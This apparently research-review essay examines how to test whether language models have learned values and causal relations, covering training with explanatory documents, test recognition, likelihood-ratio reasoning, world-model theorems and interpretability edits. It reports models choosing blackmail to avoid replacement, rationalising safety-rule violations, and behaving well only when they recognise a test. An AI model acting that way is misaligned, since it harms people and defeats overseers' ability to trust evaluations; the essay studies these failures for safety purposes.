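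The researchers tested each copy on subjects that the cheese examples didn't cover. The copy trained on the "affordable" documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the "American" documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both results held on average over four training runs.

This is a minimal pair of training sets rather than stories. The cheese examples were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference. The cheese examples also contributed, because copies trained on the documents but not the cheese examples showed the values less clearly. The cheese preferences fit both values equally well, which shows why we can't tell what a model has learned from its good conduct in training.

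Li and colleagues then applied the method to dilemmas in which an AI system learns that its company may replace it. Training on documents explaining how the system should think about its own replacement, then on examples of good conversations, cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training without the documents, on examples with written reasoning, cut it only to 48% and 14%. With far more examples, training without documents matched the result with documents on Qwen3-32B, so the main benefit of the documents may be that they reduce the training data needed.

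They also tested whether explanations work better than rules, using three documents with the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third, as long as the second, split them into many detailed sub-rules. Both longer versions led to better conduct than the bare rules, so some of the benefit of giving reasons may come from adding detail of any kind. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments couldn't rule this out.

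### Whether answers predict conduct

The Claude 4 models show that a model can give good answers about what to do and still act badly, although most normative tests assume otherwise. According to Kutasov and colleagues, nearly all of the models' training in good behaviour consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. This was enough for chat, but some of the models still chose blackmail when they controlled an email account.

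Models sometimes violated the norm even though they had learned it. In one printed example, a model that went on to blackmail Kyle first wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", but that its assigned goal of serving American interests mattered more.

Li and colleagues describe a related failure in which models trained only on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their safety rules to justify harmful actions. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reasoning was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the explained values. Here the explanations did help more than extra detail.

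To find out whether answers predict conduct, a tester has to compare the two case by case. Suppose a model faces 100 dilemmas twice, once as a question and once as a task:

| | Acts well | Acts badly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers well | 63 | 27 |
| Answers badly | 7 | 3 |

The model answers well in 90 of 100 dilemmas and acts well in 70. It acts well in 63 of the 90 where it answered well and in 7 of the 10 where it answered badly, which is 70% both times. So its answer to a given dilemma doesn't help predict what it will do there, even though both overall rates are high.

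A correlation across models, like the one for the constitution, can still be useful for prediction even if the amount of training explains all of it. If models with better answers usually behave better than others trained the same way, a developer can use the answers to guess which of them will behave best. This stops working once a developer trains a model on the questions themselves, because that can improve its answers without changing its conduct.

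### Models that recognise a test

A model's conduct in a test may not predict its conduct elsewhere, since it can behave well because it has noticed the test. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misconduct unexpectedly fell to 0%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda attributes this to the model realising it was being tested. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, tried to suppress this recognition by altering the model's internal activity during testing.

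*Teaching Claude Why* gives another reason for the low score. Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two commercial models that Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the blackmail dilemmas, and it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. The two explanations may be connected, because training on thousands of similar dilemmas gives a model practice at recognising them.

A model's output doesn't always show that it has recognised a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. They train it by checking whether a second model can rebuild the activity from those sentences. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they used the tool to find cases in which the model had apparently taken the situation for a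 test without writing so, and they supported these findings with other methods.

This problem is likely to grow. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also writes in the December 2026 post that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment, not an experimental result, but it comes from the Anthropic team that investigates such failures.

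There is also evidence that training can carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the problems on a test the agents hadn't used, in audits with long conversations, and in larger models. This is compatible with Lindsey's remark about contexts that nobody had thought to test, because developers already knew how to measure all ten problems.

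A tester can make the model less likely to recognize the test by hiding the decision in routine work. In the mountain hut, the model might spend a day ordering food, answering guests and adjusting the heating, with the request to close the vents as one of forty small jobs. This is closer to real use than a story about an affair and a shutdown, and it shows whether the model takes the gas into account when nothing in the task suggests a moral question.

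## How much right answers prove

Suppose the model in the mountain hut scenario refuses to shut the vents. It may have connected the cooling stove with the gas, or it may leave safety equipment alone whatever the situation. How strongly the refusal supports either explanation depends on how likely the refusal would be under each.

### Relation against shortcut

A tester can treat the whole test this way, with one hypothesis that the model uses the relation and another that it uses a shortcut. For each answer, the tester estimates how probable it is under each hypothesis and divides the first probability by the second. The result is the likelihood ratio. Ratios for independent answers multiply, and the total updates the odds:

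odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

Take ordinary stories first, such as glowing grills in closed tents. A model that uses the relation might get 95% of them right, and one that follows the crude rule "a device in a closed space means gas" might get 90%. Ten right answers in a row then favour the relation by only

(0.95 / 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 to 1.

The two hypotheses disagree about the electric lamp, the empty grill, and the grill outdoors beside the fan. If they predict 90% and 20% success on stories like these, three right answers favour the relation by

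(0.90 / 0.20)³ ≈ 91 to 1.

A tester who at first thought the shortcut ten times as likely as the relation would give the relation a probability of 9%. The ten ordinary answers would raise that to 15%, and the other three would raise it to 94%.

A wrong answer about the lamp favours the shortcut by 0.80 / 0.10, or 8 to 1, so two right answers and one wrong one favour the relation by only 2.5 to 1. Allowing for the mistakes that even a model using the relation makes, roughly 270 ordinary stories provide, on average, as much evidence as four for which the hypotheses predict different answers.

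Instead of guessing the 20%, the tester can measure it by writing the crude rule as a program, running it on the same stories and counting its right answers.

### Repeated stories and missing hypotheses

The figure of 91 to 1 assumes that the answers are independent. If the three stories put the same lamp in a tent, a caravan and a van, a model with a habit about lamps that happens to give the right answer will get all three right. In the extreme case, the first answer determines the other two, and all three together favour the relation by only 4.5 to 1. Three stories in which the shortcut fails for different reasons are better evidence than one story in three settings.

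The figure also leaves out every other explanation. A model might follow a better rule, "only things that glow or flame are dangerous", which would get perhaps 85% of these stories right. Three right answers favour the relation over that rule by (0.90 / 0.85)³, or 1.2 to 1. If the relation and the two rules were equally likely at the start, the relation now has a 54% probability. The tester has ruled out the crude rule, but still needs a story with something like pellane, the invented fuel that gives off gas after the fire is out, to separate the relation from the better rule.

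There is no complete list of shortcuts to check for. CLadder passed an early check because that check covered words but not comparisons between numbers.

### No mistakes in 300 stories

A model can also get a perfect score and still fail on other stories. A model that fails on 1% of stories has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting 300 independent ones right. After 300 right answers, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 10,000 failures in a million requests. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of stories, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 stories without a mistake.

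The 300 stories count for little more than 30 independent stories if they come from 30 templates and a model tends to get all the stories from a template right or all of them wrong. The limit is then close to 10%.

Even the 1% limit on the failure rate applies only to stories like those in the sample. Testing the model on three hundred stories about tents doesn't put any limit on how often it fails on stories about cars idling in the snow.

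### What choosing well requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that chooses well across a very wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. An agent is anything that makes decisions to score well on some measure. The environment is a causal graph, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

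The exact version of the theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision, which doesn't influence the part of the environment that its score depends on.
- Whoever studies the agent knows how the score depends on the decision and the environment.
- No single decision is best however the environment behaves.
- The agent chooses optimally after every local change and every random mixture of local changes. A local change sets a variable to some value, or alters its value by a rule that ignores the other variables. The agent knows which change or mixture applies.

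The agent's choices alone are then enough to recover the graph and all the probabilities for everything that influences the score. The only exceptions are environments whose probabilities and scores balance so exactly that the chance of drawing one at random is zero.

The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose Ana must either wake the sleepers or let them sleep. Waking them scores 4 points more than letting them sleep if there is gas in the tent, and 1 point less if there isn't. Let p be the probability that glowing coals fill the tent with gas. Someone runs a lottery, lighting the coals with probability q and otherwise clearing the tent of gas. Ana knows q but not the result. On average, waking them gains

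4pq − (1 − pq) = 5pq − 1

points, so she should start waking them when q reaches 1/(5p). An observer who sees her switch at q = 0.25 can work out that p is 0.8.

The observer then runs a lottery in which q is now the probability that the coals are cold, and otherwise gas is pumped into the tent. If cold coals never produce gas, Ana should stop waking people when q reaches 0.8. If she does, the observer knows that lighting the coals raises the probability of gas from 0 to 0.8, so the coals cause the gas. Richens and Everitt start with the variables that affect the score directly and work back to their causes in the same way.

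Real agents aren't optimal. If an agent's expected score is always within δ of the best possible score, the recovered probabilities have errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the recovered graph may lack weak causal links.

Answering questions about scenarios meets some of these assumptions. The answer doesn't change the story, and the model can read what changed in the edited half of a minimal pair. Richens and Everitt count ordinary prediction tasks as covered. But no test can check every mixture of changes to every relevant variable, and a few hundred pairs are a small sample of them. A yes-or-no answer also reveals less than Ana's switching point, because it shows only which side of a threshold the model's answer falls on.

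The theorem is about what an observer could recover from the agent's choices, not how the agent makes them. Block's table would also satisfy it if someone filled in the best choice for every lottery.

### Goals with several steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result in which the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The agent sees the whole environment and pursues goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in order. For each goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. An observer can use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

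√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

An observer can estimate P, the probability that an action leads to a given outcome, by offering the agent two mutually exclusive goals and noting which it pursues. If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.1), the estimate is off by at most 0.11 when goals can have up to 51 subgoals (n = 51) and 0.03 when they can have up to 501. Even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

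Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01 and n is 51, the error can be as large as 0.02, so an agent could meet this standard while treating a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible. A tester who cares about such accidents has to ask about them specifically.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the very next state needs no such model, because it can choose perfectly even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Most scenario questions ask for one decision, so the 2025 result is more relevant to models that carry out long tasks. The 2024 theorem does apply to single decisions, because the environment changes in that theorem.

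Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that can't see the whole environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a version of the 2024 theorem for decisions that do affect the environment.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Two well-known experiments seem to suggest the opposite, because the models in them did very well without learning how their world works. In the first, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, such as "north, north-east, east". One model learned from shortest routes and another from random routes. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest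 route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

A model's legal turns are weak evidence that it has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore used two stricter measures. The first is whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The second is whether it allows some different continuations after routes that lead to different places. A perfect score on each is 1.

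| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Treats routes to the same place alike | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Finds continuations that tell two places apart | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, random detour at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, random detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, random detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

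Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the routes from the model trained on random wanderings. The map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the models' maps were incoherent.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the models' internal activity and found that conclusion to be half right. The model trained on shortest routes did have a poor map, even though it produced excellent routes. The model trained on random routes had an accurate map but sometimes failed to track its position on it.

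### Orbits without gravity

In the second experiment, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*). The model predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The simulations used Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

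The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

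This kind of test measures what a model learns easily. A model that already represents the quantities in Newton's law should need only a few examples to learn something that depends on them. In a broader version, Vafa and colleagues trained the model on many small, artificial tasks of this kind. The model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

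The way Vafa's team presented the data was part of the cause. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the team had divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn which positions were next to each other and learned this imperfectly. Liu's team used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. Their models fitted ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, when given a long history of positions, but formed representations of Newton's forces when given only the most recent positions.

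Kepler's ellipses predict undisturbed orbits as well as Newton's law does, so accurate predictions of such orbits can't show which of the two a model has learned. A better test would be to ask what happens to a planet if its sun suddenly loses half its mass, because continuing the old ellipse would give the wrong answer.

Neither experiment contradicts the theorems, which apply only to agents that do well across many changes or many long goals. The model trained on shortest routes failed when detours affected 1% of turns. The orbit model had predicted how planets move under unchanged conditions but failed when the task changed. The theorem from 2024 implies that an agent without a causal model must choose badly after some change, so a tester should look for that change. The taxi model that handled detours also had an accurate map.

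### Why wrong answers are ambiguous too

A model can also answer wrongly even when it has learned the relation. The prompt may be unclear, the model may lack a fact about something in the scenario, such as charcoal, or the answer key may be wrong. In the dispute over *MoReBench*, models asked to write the rubric included considerations that they had left out of their ordinary answers.

Suppose 30% of the stories about lamps and empty grills have such a fault, and the tester marks every answer to a faulty story wrong. A model that uses the relation now gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the stories wrong, and one that uses the shortcut gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86% wrong. A mistake then favours the shortcut by only 2.3 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. A right answer still favours the relation by 4.5 to 1, because it can come only from a sound story. (If a faulty key happens to agree with the shortcut, right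 answers become misleading as well.)

The orbit study contains an ambiguous failure of this sort. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, then asked for the force at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and didn't mention force. Newton's law was surely in all three models' training data, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied.

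The taxi map shows how overlooking a hypothesis can lead researchers to misread a model's failures. Vafa and colleagues considered that the model might have the right map and make occasional slips. To test this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan than the model's did. This ruled out random slips but not a model that loses track of its location in particular circumstances, which is what Beckmann and colleagues found.

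### Moving the taxi from the inside

To find out, the researchers had to examine the model's internal activity. For each of about 4,500 intersections, they averaged the activity over many moments when the taxi was there, then subtracted the overall average to get a pattern for that intersection. On new rides, these patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

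The researchers could read the taxi's position from the model, but that doesn't prove the model uses it, so they also changed the stored position. While the taxi was at one intersection, they replaced that intersection's pattern with the pattern of another, from which a different turn led to the destination. If the model uses its stored position, it should make the turn that is right for the new intersection. It did in 93% of 200 cases. It made that turn in 8% of cases when they used patterns from random intersections, and never without an edit.

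Being able to read information from a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses it. Vafa and colleagues could read the taxi's position from the activity of the model trained on shortest routes 91% of the time, but Beckmann and colleagues' edits worked in most trials for only 15% of intersections.

They also traced failures to overlap between the model's patterns for different intersections. After a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. Such rides were rare in training but more common in the tests. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal throughout, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63% to 72%. Losing track of its position therefore explains some of the model's failures with detours, but many remained.

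Intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so a model that mistakes one for another will often still make a legal turn. Its answer is then right despite the mistake, which is another reason ordinary questions reveal so little about what the model has learned.

Richens and colleagues warn that evidence from editing a model's internals can be circular, because expecting the model to respond consistently to an edit comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. But the taxi edits could have failed, and they mostly did fail in the model trained on shortest routes.

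A street map is an easy case because the researchers knew every intersection and legal turn in advance, whereas nobody has such a list for everything that can happen in a tent. A tester could still look inside the model for a pattern that represents whether the coals are glowing, switch it to "cold" without changing the text, and ask both questions again. If the model uses the relation, it should stop predicting headaches and advising Ana to have the grill taken out, while a similar edit to its representation of the tent's colour should change neither answer. If only the prediction about headaches changes, the advice to Ana must depend on something else.
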